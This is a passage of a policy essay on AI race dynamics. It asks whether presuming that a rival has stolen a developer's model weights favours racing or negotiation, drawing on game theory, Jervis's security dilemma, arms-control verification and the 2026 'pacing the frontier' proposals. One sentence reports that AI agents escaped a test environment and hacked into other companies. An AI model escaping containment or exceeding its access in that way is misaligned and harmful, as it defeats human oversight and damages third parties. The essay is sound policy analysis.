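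A serious problem with the plan to secure the labs and then race is that good security would take away China's safest way of keeping up. The danger is greatest if a small lead can be decisive, which is also when the potential benefit of racing is greatest.

### The race as a game

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the choice as a game in which each of two sides either races or holds back. They begin with the view of those who favor racing, then change one payoff at a time. Higher numbers are better for the side that receives them, and only their order is meant to matter.

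| One side's payoff | Racing advocates' view | Racing is more dangerous | A decisive lead is less likely | Cooperation has added benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best choice if the rival holds back | Race | Race | Tie | Hold back |
| Best choice if the rival races | Race | Race | Race | Race |

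The first version is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival holds back, racing yields 4 instead of 3. If the rival races, racing yields 2 instead of 0. So each side races no matter what it expects the other to do, and each gets 2, though each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

The paper then cuts the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because a race raises the risks of war, misuse and losing control of AI. It also gives safety researchers less time to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because a side whose rival races gets 1 by racing and 0 by cooperating, so making the race more dangerous for both sides does not by itself give either a reason to stop.

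Next they cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, partly because a rival could catch up by stealing the weights, or could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centers. They count theft against racing because it makes a decisive lead harder to get.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true if "dominant" means strictly better in every case, since racing and holding back now both yield 3 when the rival holds back. But racing still weakly dominates: it is never worse, and it is better if the rival races. If *q* is the probability that the rival races, the expected advantage of racing is

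[3(1 − *q*) + *q*] − 3(1 − *q*) = *q*.

So with these payoffs, even a slight suspicion that the rival will race favors racing. The result also depends on the payoff falling to exactly 3. At 3.5 the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, and at 2.5 each side would prefer to hold back if the other did. The paper calls only for a modest reduction, which is too vague to determine which case applies.

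The paper's last change raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation could reduce the risks of AI and of war. This creates a trust dilemma, in which each side does best by holding back if the other does too, but should still race if it expects the other to race. Taken at face value, these payoffs make holding back the better choice as long as the chance that the rival races is below two thirds. This result depends on the assumed benefit of cooperation. The paper does not estimate how likely the necessary international cooperation is, so the 5 represents what an agreement would be worth if the two sides could reach one and trust it.

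All four versions give both sides the same payoffs, but presumed theft is one-sided. A thief that holds back from its own frontier research can still copy what the victim produces, so its payoff for holding back alone should be higher than 0. If that payoff is higher than 1, the thief does better by copying than by racing. The victim can't copy the thief's work unless it can steal too, so it may feel that it has to keep racing, even though the thief has less reason to race than before.

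### A 10% risk against a 20% risk

Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of the system. It also believes that if it does not build, there is a 20% chance that China will, which would lead either to loss of control or to Chinese military dominance. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will build, because 10% is less than 20%, even though it is risking human extinction. Katzke and Futerman use the example to show how a state concerned with its own survival could make this choice, but they argue that states that understand the dangers would prefer mutual restraint.

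Presumed theft raises the Chinese risk above 20%. Suppose that a stolen copy would increase it to 60%, and that the United States sees a 50% chance that China has one. The United States would then estimate the risk at 40%, the average of the two figures, so building now looks much safer than abstaining.

But this comparison assumes that building removes the Chinese risk completely. A China that has stolen an advanced American model might still build its own superintelligence, or steal the finished American one. If the Chinese risk is still 30% after America builds, and the two risks are independent, the total risk is

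1 − (0.9 × 0.7) = 37%.

That is only slightly better than the 40% risk of abstaining. If the Chinese risk is still 35%, the total is 41.5% and America would do better to abstain. The two options carry equal risk when building reduces the Chinese risk from 40% to one third.

Haste could also make the American project more dangerous. If racing raises America's risk from 10% to 15%, and the Chinese risk after building is 30%, the total risk is 40.5%, and the extra 5 percentage points have removed the whole advantage of building.

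The result in this example therefore depends most on how much an American superintelligence would reduce the danger from China's. The reduction might be large if the American system gave the United States lasting military dominance, but small if China could soon copy it. A company has even less reason than a government to expect a large reduction, since it has no army or treaty to restrain a foreign state.

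### Who pays for the rival's progress?

A developer whose work keeps leaking pays for some of its rival's progress. Katzke and Futerman warn that this could make an American project self-defeating. In the worked example, a thief that takes a new copy every six months advances as fast as its victim in the long run, however slow its own research is. Suppose a dangerous capability is 18 units beyond the victim's current model. At its original pace, the victim would reach it in 18 months, and the thief would have it by month 26 at the latest. If extra spending speeds the victim up by 50%, both dates come six months earlier, at month 12 for the victim and month 20 at the latest for the thief.

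Advocates of an American lead can reply that the thief gets the model but not the chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the most significant factor America can control in keeping China from catching up. Anthropic cites an estimate that China's Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2026 and 2% in 2027. According to another estimate, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its export controls. Anthropic expects this advantage to compound, because more computing power allows more experiments, which yield better methods.

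This reply is strong as long as China cannot get the chips another way. Anthropic itself cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. Aschenbrenner also thought China might outbuild the United States, because it had added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States had in total.

Deployment, the use of AI throughout the economy and the armed forces, is a less certain advantage. American companies would keep their customers after a theft, but China might still deploy AI faster.

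If computing power is the advantage that a thief cannot copy, a government that presumes theft has good reason to build data centers and power plants and to enforce its export controls. It has much less reason to want its companies to shorten their safety tests, because that would bring new models sooner, which the thief can copy.

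## Why might presumed theft be a reason to cooperate?

Once a rival has a developer's model, secrecy still slows the developer down but protects much less. If the developer also expects its next advances to leak, it could gain more from an agreement that holds both sides back than from a lead it cannot keep. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, and the Franck Report made similar arguments about the atomic bomb in 1945. The argument works only if the rival also wants an agreement and each side can check that the other keeps it.

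### The espionage dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that China may keep pace with an American superintelligence project by spying on it, and may attack the project if it cannot spy. They consider three ways out of this dilemma, and none is attractive. China's leaders might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, but foreign governments can watch its data centers, electricity use, supply chains and researchers. Or China might think its own chances of winning were too good to risk a war, but that would require a very close race, in which neither side had time to spare for safety.

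Presumed theft puts the two countries in roughly that close race. A rival running a stolen copy has less reason to bomb the victim's data centers, since its next copy would also come from them. But if the victim then stops the theft, the rival may expect to fall behind for good. Katzke and Futerman add that extreme security could drive away talented staff, and that concentrating the work in a few places would make it easier to destroy in one attack. A government that plans to stop the theft therefore has a reason to start negotiating first, while the rival still feels fairly safe.

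This argument assumes that the first country with superintelligence could defeat any other, even one with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman take this assumption from advocates of racing to show what follows from it, and don't defend it themselves. If AI changed military power only gradually, China would have less reason to attack, but the United States would have less reason to race. The threat of attack also applies only between states, since a company whose domestic competitor has copied its model risks losing its lead rather than being attacked.

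### Restraint as a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman model the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma. One side's payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 2 | 1 |

The paper's table unusually lists the column player's payoff first. A reader who assumes the usual order will conclude that holding back is always best, which contradicts the paper's explanation of the game.

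Racing alone yields only 2 because even the winner could suffer badly. It might provoke a war while racing or lose control of the system. Even if it avoided both, the few people in charge of the system would have enough power to overthrow their own government. Katzke and Futerman think that an American superintelligence could end American democracy, which many advocates of racing want to protect.

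Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back then yields 10*p* on average, and racing yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if

10*p* > 1 + *p*, so *p* > 1/9.

A government should therefore hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. This threshold depends on the payoffs, which are illustrative. With the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give for a world where cooperation has added benefits, it rises to one third.

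A stolen copy lets the thief start from the victim's level, so the thief is more likely to win if it races while the victim holds back. Suppose this raises the thief's payoff for racing alone from 2 to 6. Racing then yields 6*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 5*p*, and the thief's threshold rises from 1/9 to 1/5. The victim can expect to gain less from racing alone, because the thief may copy whatever the victim achieves. But if the victim's payoff for racing alone falls from 2 to 1, its threshold only falls from 1/9 to 1/10. With these numbers, the theft increases the thief's incentive to race more than it reduces the victim's.

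A thief that holds back alone can keep copying the victim, which has an offsetting effect. If holding back alone is worth 0.5 to the thief instead of 0, its threshold returns to 1/9.

### How good would inspections have to be?

Inspections have to deter cheating in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a trust dilemma they only have to reassure each side that the other is complying. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still provide that reassurance.

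The Bayesian arithmetic used earlier for undetected thefts gives an idea of how far. Suppose each government starts out thinking there is only a 10% chance that the other is holding back. Inspectors then look for a secret project and find nothing. If they had a probability *c* of finding any project that existed, and never raise false alarms, the chance that the other side is holding back is now

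0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − *c*)).

Inspectors need only an 11% chance of finding a secret project to bring this up to 1/9, but they need a 56% chance to bring it up to 1/5. So a victim with a threshold of about 1/9 could accept a fairly superficial inspection of the thief's laboratories, while a thief with a threshold of 1/5 would need to inspect the victim's much more closely.

### Does inspection cost less once the secrets are gone?

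Arms races waste money that both sides could spend on something else, yet states seldom agree to stop them. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because the openness needed to show compliance can also expose a state's weaknesses to its enemy. If every form of inspection reveals either too little or too much, both sides keep arming. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, likewise writes that adversaries must prove their compliance without making themselves more vulnerable to espionage.

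Presumed theft only partly solves this problem. A developer gives away little by showing inspectors a checkpoint that their government has already stolen, but it doesn't know that the theft happened. If it puts the chance at 47%, as in the earlier example, there is a 53% chance that it would be showing the rival something new. It must also keep the checkpoint from criminals and other states, and every inspector with access is another person who could leak it.

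An agreement about future models, however, may require inspectors to examine training runs that are still in progress, and those contain the secrets most worth keeping. The developer loses less by showing them if the thefts continue. If a thief takes a new copy every six months, the developer's progress leaks after three months on average, so inspections reveal it only about three months early. If the developer has just stopped the thefts, inspections could reveal its progress much earlier than it would otherwise get out, so better security makes the developer less willing to let inspectors in.

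Inspectors could also learn things the thief didn't take, such as training methods that the weights don't reveal, or how a data center could be sabotaged. The thief has its own secrets, which the theft didn't expose, and it may be especially reluctant to admit inspectors who could find the stolen copy.

Some checks require no access. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centers, which would be visible by satellite. A rival that counts them learns nothing it could not already find out. Governments could also train the largest models on separate computers from those their armed forces use to run AI, so that inspectors of one would learn little about the other. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could provide further evidence. These methods would be useful with or without a theft, so presumed theft strengthens the case for inspection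 only where inspectors need access.

Katzke and Futerman are much less hopeful about agreements on AI in general. They draw on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control is hardest when inspectors cannot tell military from civilian uses and when a technology is deeply embedded in the economy and the armed forces. General-purpose AI models have both problems. A superintelligence project would be easier to identify, and nobody would yet depend on its product. A stolen copy of a current model is general-purpose, so a treaty could do little about how the thief uses it, but it could do more about what either side builds next.

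### Why would a successful thief agree to stop?

A thief that gets new models for almost nothing may see no reason to negotiate. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, even if there has been no theft. To encourage a deal that binds both sides, Salib wants the United States to be ready to threaten to hold China back.

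Theft could make Beijing more willing to accept a freeze, because the freeze would no longer lock it into a distant second place. In the earlier worked example, the thief is only two months behind when the stolen copy enters service, so a freeze at that moment would leave the two sides nearly equal. Washington might then be the reluctant side, because if it expects to stop further thefts, it can rebuild its lead by continuing development.

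The thief also depends on the victim for new models. The victim may improve its security or slow its research, and either would leave the thief with less to copy. A thief that expects this has more reason to make a deal while it is still close behind. A war, or a later AI system that nobody can control, would be as dangerous for the thief as for the victim.

None of this will persuade a thief that expects to win and doesn't fear the consequences. If racing alone were worth 15 to it, instead of 6, it would prefer that to the 10 it gets from mutual restraint. It would no longer be in a trust dilemma, and reassurance from inspections would not be enough. Suppose getting caught returns both sides to a race, which is worth 1 to the thief. If the chance of getting caught is *d*, cheating yields an expected 15(1 − *d*) + *d*, which is less than 10 only if *d* is above 5/14, or about 36%. The inspectors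 would also have to find the cheating early enough for the victim to get back into the race, or the thief would still gain from it.

Katzke and Futerman think such enforcement would rarely be necessary, because leaders who understood the dangers would not want to cheat. That is hard to assume about a government that has just stolen the other side's most valuable technology. The theft shows that the government wants to keep up, but the government might not race if it no longer had to.

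### Copies that inspectors never find

One person can carry a model's weights on a few drives, so a thief could easily hand over some copies and keep another. This would make an agreement to delete a stolen model almost impossible to verify.

If a rival may have a hidden copy of a model, a freeze on further development works much better than a promise to go back to weaker models. Under a freeze, the victim keeps its own version, so a thief with a hidden copy is no stronger than the victim. If both sides promised to give up the model, the hidden copy could give the thief a dangerous advantage. Presumed theft is therefore a reason to negotiate about models that nobody has built yet.

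Even under a freeze, the thief could use its copy in secret. Running millions of copies or training a much bigger model would require large data centers, which other governments might notice. But the thief could use the model on a small scale to plan cyberattacks, help design a weapon, or look for more efficient training methods. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that verification would be less promising if developers could spread training over many sites or train superintelligence with much less computing power. A stolen model that is good at AI research could help the thief do this. An agreement based on counting data centers may therefore become less reliable, and the two sides would need to revise it as training methods improved.

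### What governments and companies can do

Only governments can sign a treaty or give foreign inspectors a right to enter. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. People could keep using current AI systems that are safe. Verification is central to the plan because the parties don't trust each other.

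Smaller steps are possible without a treaty. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them. It also recommends that national AI institutes develop verification technology together. In November 2026, Amodei praised the White House for establishing a hotline with China to report AI incidents. A hotline could give each side some practice in telling the other about its problems, though it places no limits on either side.

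A company can't do any of this, but it can support legislation, help a rival (for example by sharing safety methods), or slow down, either alone or on condition that others do too. A promise to slow down if others do is a weak form of what Katzke and Futerman call a commitment device, because a company that publicly breaks it loses credibility. They doubt that any such device could work between states whose survival was at stake. Between companies in one country, a law can serve as the commitment device by punishing those that exceed its limits.

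Without a law, a company that slows down may lose customers to its competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the prisoner's dilemma to the labs for this reason. A conditional promise to slow down also requires each company to see what the others are doing. American companies could rely on outside evaluators for this, but a foreign thief would be unlikely to admit those evaluators.

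A developer that slows down alone loses less of its lead to a thief than to an independent competitor, because the thief slows down too. In the worked example with a theft every six months, if the victim slows from 1 unit a month to 0.8, the thief also slows to 0.8 in the long run, and the gap cycles between 1.6 and 2.8 units instead of between 2 and 4.4. The victim stays ahead and gains time for safety work.

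This stops working if the victim slows below the pace the thief could keep up without further thefts. At 0.5 units a month, the victim is 1 unit ahead when a stolen copy enters service, but the thief advances 0.6 a month by its own research and catches up ten months later. If the stolen model has raised the thief's own pace to 0.9, the victim can hardly slow down at all. To decide how far to slow down, a company would have to know how much of its rival's progress comes from copying, which is difficult when it isn't sure that a theft has happened.

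### The pacing proposals of 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reported. More than 1,200 people signed within about a day. They wanted the means to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary", but did not call for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

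According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI responded that the world might at some point need to pace AI progress and offered to help develop the means to do so. A week before the letter, the company had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

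Amodei's first essay on the subject, in September, proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, that democratic governments and industry control the pace of AI together, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Later that month, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The second essay followed on November 30 and concentrated on American law. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes its main proposals:

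- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees.
- The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Developers would wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.

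On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

Anthropic has taken some steps alone. It postponed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, partly to protect their weights better (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on later ones.

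Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay in training will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though this is probably slightly too low. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months. These estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

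A waiting period works badly if a thief can take the new model on its first day. Suppose the thief needs two months to adapt it. With a 60-day wait, both sides would start using the model for research at about the same time, and with a 90-day wait the thief would start a month before the developer. Amodei's plan therefore needs good security as well as law, and it makes sense that Anthropic decided to spend part of its delay on protecting weights.

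David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out smaller ones. He argued that the big laboratories could afford the fixed costs of testing, while companies making many small, customized models could not. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially those that anyone can download and modify. Sacks's objection has some force against rules that apply to everyone, but much less against limits on only the most capable models.

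Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that in September Sacks had already told the companies to slow down if they wanted to, without asking for anything in return. Sacks wanted product liability to discipline developers by making them pay for harm their products caused. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants to keep liability but doesn't think it is enough. Liability is especially weak against a foreign thief, because an American court may be able to make Anthropic pay for harm done by its model but has little power over a foreign intelligence service running a copy.

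American legislation has the same limitation. Amodei responds that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China, including the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which Amodei supports. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, and that the United States is nowhere near that far ahead. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, Lifland would have the United States resume, but only as fast as it had to.

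Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Presumed theft increases that danger, since a rival with a copy of the model could use the pause to overtake its developer. It also weakens Amodei's assurance that America's lead leaves room for caution. Someone who believes China already has the model has more reason than Amodei to want an early agreement with China, and more reason than Lifland to fear pausing before there is one.

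## Can the presumption bring about what it fears?

Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about how China would respond to an American pause. The rival's response also matters because it can make a false presumption come true. A developer that wrongly believes a rival has its model may speed up so visibly that the rival starts to race, or guard the model so loosely that somebody steals it.

### The security dilemma

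The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of how this happens between states in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A householder can put bars on the windows without endangering the neighbors, but a state can seldom make itself safer without making other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and the same navy could raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. No higher authority can enforce a state's promise of good behavior, and even a peaceful government can't bind its successors.

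The dilemma is worse when leaders don't realize they look threatening. A government that thinks its peaceful aims are obvious will take any objection as a sign of the objector's guilt. Jervis cites a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them.

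The dilemma is milder between two American companies, which share a government. But a company can trigger it between states, because a foreign government may see the company's decision to speed up as a decision by the company's country.

### Fearful rivals and ambitious ones

Threats may restrain an ambitious rival but provoke a frightened one. Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) set out two models of how wars start, and an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, compares them.

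In the spiral model, a government threatens or punishes a rival, hoping it will behave better. The rival becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. The government concludes that it was too mild and punishes the rival more, until two states with minor differences are close to war. In the deterrence model, the government makes a concession instead. The rival concludes that threats work and demands more. When the government finally refuses, the rival doesn't believe it and goes too far.

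In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) associated the spiral with the First World War and failed deterrence with the Second, though he thought neither war fitted its model exactly. He also thought that people who argue about the two models mostly disagree about what a particular rival wants. Arguments over whether to race China or negotiate with it are often disagreements about what China wants.

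### When is the dilemma most dangerous?

In Jervis's 1978 article, the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defense and whether a state can tell a rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones. Together, these two conditions give four cases.

| | Attack is easier | Defense is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations look alike | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states have to behave like aggressors | A dilemma remains, but both sides can be fairly secure |
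| Preparations look different | Aggression is possible, but peaceful states can recognize each other and get some warning | Doubly stable |

Stealing a model is currently easier than preventing the theft, since no developer is known to be near SL5. It is much less clear whether using a lead in AI to overpower a rival is also easier than resisting the attempt. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that whoever gets AGI first would have such a large advantage that either side might launch an unfinished and unsafe system to stop the other from being first. If a few months' lead gave no such power, a government could safely wait to see what its rival did.

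Leaders act on their beliefs about how much moving first helps, and those beliefs can be wrong. Before 1914, European governments thought that whoever attacked first would win quickly. Jervis points out that trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage, and that leaders who had known this would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory. Officials who think a short lead in AI is decisive may likewise race for a lead that turns out to be worth little.

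Offensive and defensive preparations in AI look much alike. The same data center can train a model to repair software or to break into it, so a rival that counts buildings and power lines can tell only that the developer is speeding up. Better protection for model weights is easier to recognize as defensive. It resembles Russia's choice of a different railroad gauge, which Jervis uses as an example of a barrier that hinders invaders without threatening anyone.

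Even a barrier can worry a neighbor, though. In 1936 the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would realize that France could not enter German territory, and would change their policies. A developer that secures its models while racing to build stronger ones could cause similar alarm. AI is therefore close to the doubly dangerous case if a short lead is decisive. If it isn't, the two sides still can't easily judge each other's intentions, but they have more time to do so.

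### The racing loop

Suppose an American developer presumes that China has copied its model, and is wrong. The mistake could lead to a real race as follows:

1. The developer shortens its safety tests and starts a larger training run. Washington helps it get electricity and tightens export controls.
2. Beijing sees the new data centers and hears the speeches. It knows that it has stolen nothing, so it doesn't realize that the Americans are reacting to a theft. It concludes that they want to dominate China.
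3. Beijing puts more money into its own frontier models and tells its spies to find out what the Americans are building, and to copy it if they can.
4. The developer detects an intrusion, or sees a surprisingly good Chinese model, and decides that it was right all along. It speeds up again.

Chinese state media already interpret American policy in roughly this way. In March 2025, the Global Times article *What is behind the rise of 'China AI threat' narrative* compared American technology controls to those of CoCom, the Cold War body that kept advanced technology from communist countries. The article shows that the hostile interpretation is readily available to China's leaders, though they may not privately believe it.

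Speeding up could provoke a peaceful rival, though an American official might still think it safest. Jervis cites Richard Perle, a former assistant secretary of defense, who said that the United States should build up its arms whenever it doubted Soviet intentions. Perle reasoned that the country would need the arms if the Soviets were aggressive and would only have wasted money if they weren't. He overlooked the possibility that the arms would frighten a peaceful Soviet Union into building more of its own.

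How far the loop goes depends on how strongly each side responds. Suppose the developer speeds up by 10% of its original pace, and each side then answers the other's latest increase with one *k* times as large. When *k* is below 1, the increases eventually add up to

developer: 10 / (1 − *k*²) percent; rival: 10*k* / (1 − *k*²) percent.

With *k* at 0.5, the developer ends up about 13% faster and the rival about 7% faster. With *k* at 0.9, the figures are 53% and 47%, so a false alarm has made both sides about 50% faster. If *k* is 1 or more, both keep speeding up until they run out of money, chips or electricity. The formula is only an illustration, but it fits Jervis's argument that an arms race settles down when defense is easier, because each side can then answer an increase with a smaller one.

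In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) model a repeated security dilemma. They distinguish three problems: uncertainty about what an adversary wants or can do, poor observation of its actions, and uncertainty about what it believes. The two sides in the model can gradually learn about each other, but they can also get caught in spirals, traps and cycles of conflict. All three problems arise with presumed theft. The developer doesn't know what the rival wants, can't see whether it stole the model, and may not realize that the rival doesn't know why the developer is speeding up.

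Growing hostility does not prove that a spiral caused it. Tension between the United States and Japan rose throughout the 1930s, but Jervis argues that the exchange of threats mostly revealed an existing conflict, because Japan would risk defeat to dominate China and the United States would fight to prevent it. According to Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Jervis's 2001 article on the Cold War also denied that the security dilemma had caused that conflict. Likewise, if China sped up after an American sprint, it might have been planning to do so anyway.

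### Was China racing?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a country is racing to AGI if it makes decisions about frontier AI mainly to get there before others. By that definition, a country can have excellent AI companies without racing.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China did not appear to be racing. Most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close and thought current methods were promising but probably not enough to reach it. The country's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and there was no sign of a large Chinese Manhattan Project. The government was instead encouraging businesses to adopt AI through its AI+ program, to move the economy away from cheap exports.

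Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also described Chinese work on safety. The government had been preparing an AI law since 2023, and in February 2025 leading Chinese experts launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke concluded that the real race was between American companies, which used the fear of China to argue against regulation.

The advisers' doubts are probably the strongest part of this evidence, but also the most likely to be out of date, because AI has advanced a great deal since 2025. The safety work is weaker evidence, as a country can set up a safety institute and still race. A secret project might not appear in official plans, though its data centers would be hard to hide.

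Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) describes how technology companies have promoted the idea of a race in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it doesn't independently confirm his view of China, but it suggests that Americans' belief that China is racing is poor evidence that it is.

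*Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* makes the most detailed case from 2026 that China has other priorities. Graylin, who spent 35 years working for American technology companies in China, argues in it that Chinese companies mainly want to spread "good enough" AI widely and cheaply, and that they compete with each other far more than they cooperate against the United States. But they have also largely caught up. Graylin puts the gap between the two countries' best models at two to three months, compared with earlier estimates of 12 to 14.

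The narrower gap could mean that China has begun to race, or that its companies have become good at copying and at working with few chips. Beijing's chip policy is better evidence. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, the Chinese government made its companies get approval before buying them, which in Graylin's view slows China's own labs. A government desperate to reach AGI first would probably have let its companies buy as many as they could. But Beijing might be protecting Chinese chipmakers to prepare for a longer contest. Graylin acknowledges that Beijing can direct companies when it thinks vital interests are at stake, and that it has pushed leading labs to adapt their models to Chinese chips.

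Graylin is an advocate for narrower export controls and more cooperation, and Anthropic is an advocate on the other side. Anthropic's evidence of large state investment and of private Chinese models points toward a race. So does the American agencies' accusation that six companies distilled American models, probably with Beijing's knowledge. But companies that only wanted customers would also have good reason to distill models and keep their best ones private. The hotline for AI incidents suggests that Beijing is willing to discuss the dangers, but it is weak evidence of how fast Beijing wants to develop AI.

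Chinese companies are clearly chasing American ones, but none of this evidence shows that the Chinese government has made reaching AGI first its main aim. If it hasn't, a visible American sprint could do a lot of harm by persuading it to do so. If it is already racing, the sprint would change its behavior less, and the developer's fear would be better founded.

### The cooperative loop

A developer can also bring about a theft by giving up on secrecy. Suppose again that it wrongly presumes its model has been copied. Researchers ask why they should put up with slow, locked-down computers to protect something they think the rival already has. The company gives more people access to the weights and puts off the next security upgrade, or it shares details of its work to win the rival's trust. Somebody then steals a checkpoint, probably a newer one than the company thought it had lost. Managers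 take the theft as proof that secrets never last, and relax security further.

The racing loop requires a rival to respond to what the developer does, but relaxed security can lead to theft with just one opportunistic thief, who need not be the rival the developer had in mind. Suppose China and three other groups want the model, and good security gives each an independent 10% chance of stealing it within a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If relaxed security raises each group's chance to 30%, the chance of at least one theft rises to 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Presuming that China has already stolen the model therefore doesn't justify relaxing security against the other three.

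If a developer thinks there is a 47% chance that a rival has its model, publishing the weights immediately makes it certain. Horowitz's argument comes close to this, since he went from calling secrecy a delusion to recommending open models. A guess that someone has stolen a model is a poor reason to publish it, though there may be good commercial or scientific reasons to do so.

A government would make a similar mistake if it dropped its export controls because it presumed that China had the models. Even if China had stolen them, dropping the controls would help it get computing power that the theft didn't provide.

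### When an offer looks like weakness

Offering to cooperate can encourage more theft, even if the developer keeps its security tight. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout lists conditions under which concessions are most dangerous: the rival knows its aims are larger than it admits, its demands are illegitimate, it is strong, or the concession adds to its power. A state that has stolen a model knows it did, so if the victim then proposes a freeze, the state may conclude that stealing made the victim negotiate and that stealing more would get it better terms.

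This has happened with other kinds of restraint. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) writes that Stalin approved the North Korean invasion of 1950 only because he was convinced that the United States would not resist. Jervis's 1978 article cites British policy toward Hitler as an example of treating an aggressor as if he were merely insecure. The British were so anxious to avoid another needless war like the one in 1914 that they tried to satisfy German grievances, which would have been sensible with a different Germany.

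The risk of cooperating depends on what the victim offers. A promise to limit the next training run gives the rival no new capability, and the victim can withdraw it. Advanced chips would make the rival stronger even if it later broke the agreement, and that added strength could lead it to demand more. A government that isn't sure what its rival wants should therefore start with offers that add little to the rival's power.

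If the rival government has stolen nothing, an offer to cooperate that presumes a theft sounds like an accusation. The government can't disprove it, because no inspection could show that it has no hidden copy. It may also suspect that the Americans invented the theft to justify inspections or new sanctions. An offer that mentions only the shared danger of future models would avoid these problems.

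### Why the presumption is hard to correct

A developer that presumes its model was stolen can explain anything the rival does, so it never has to reconsider. If the rival releases an impressive model, the developer can say it must have used the stolen weights. If the rival releases nothing, the developer can say it is using them in secret. If the rival offers to open its laboratories, the developer can say it may have moved the copy first.

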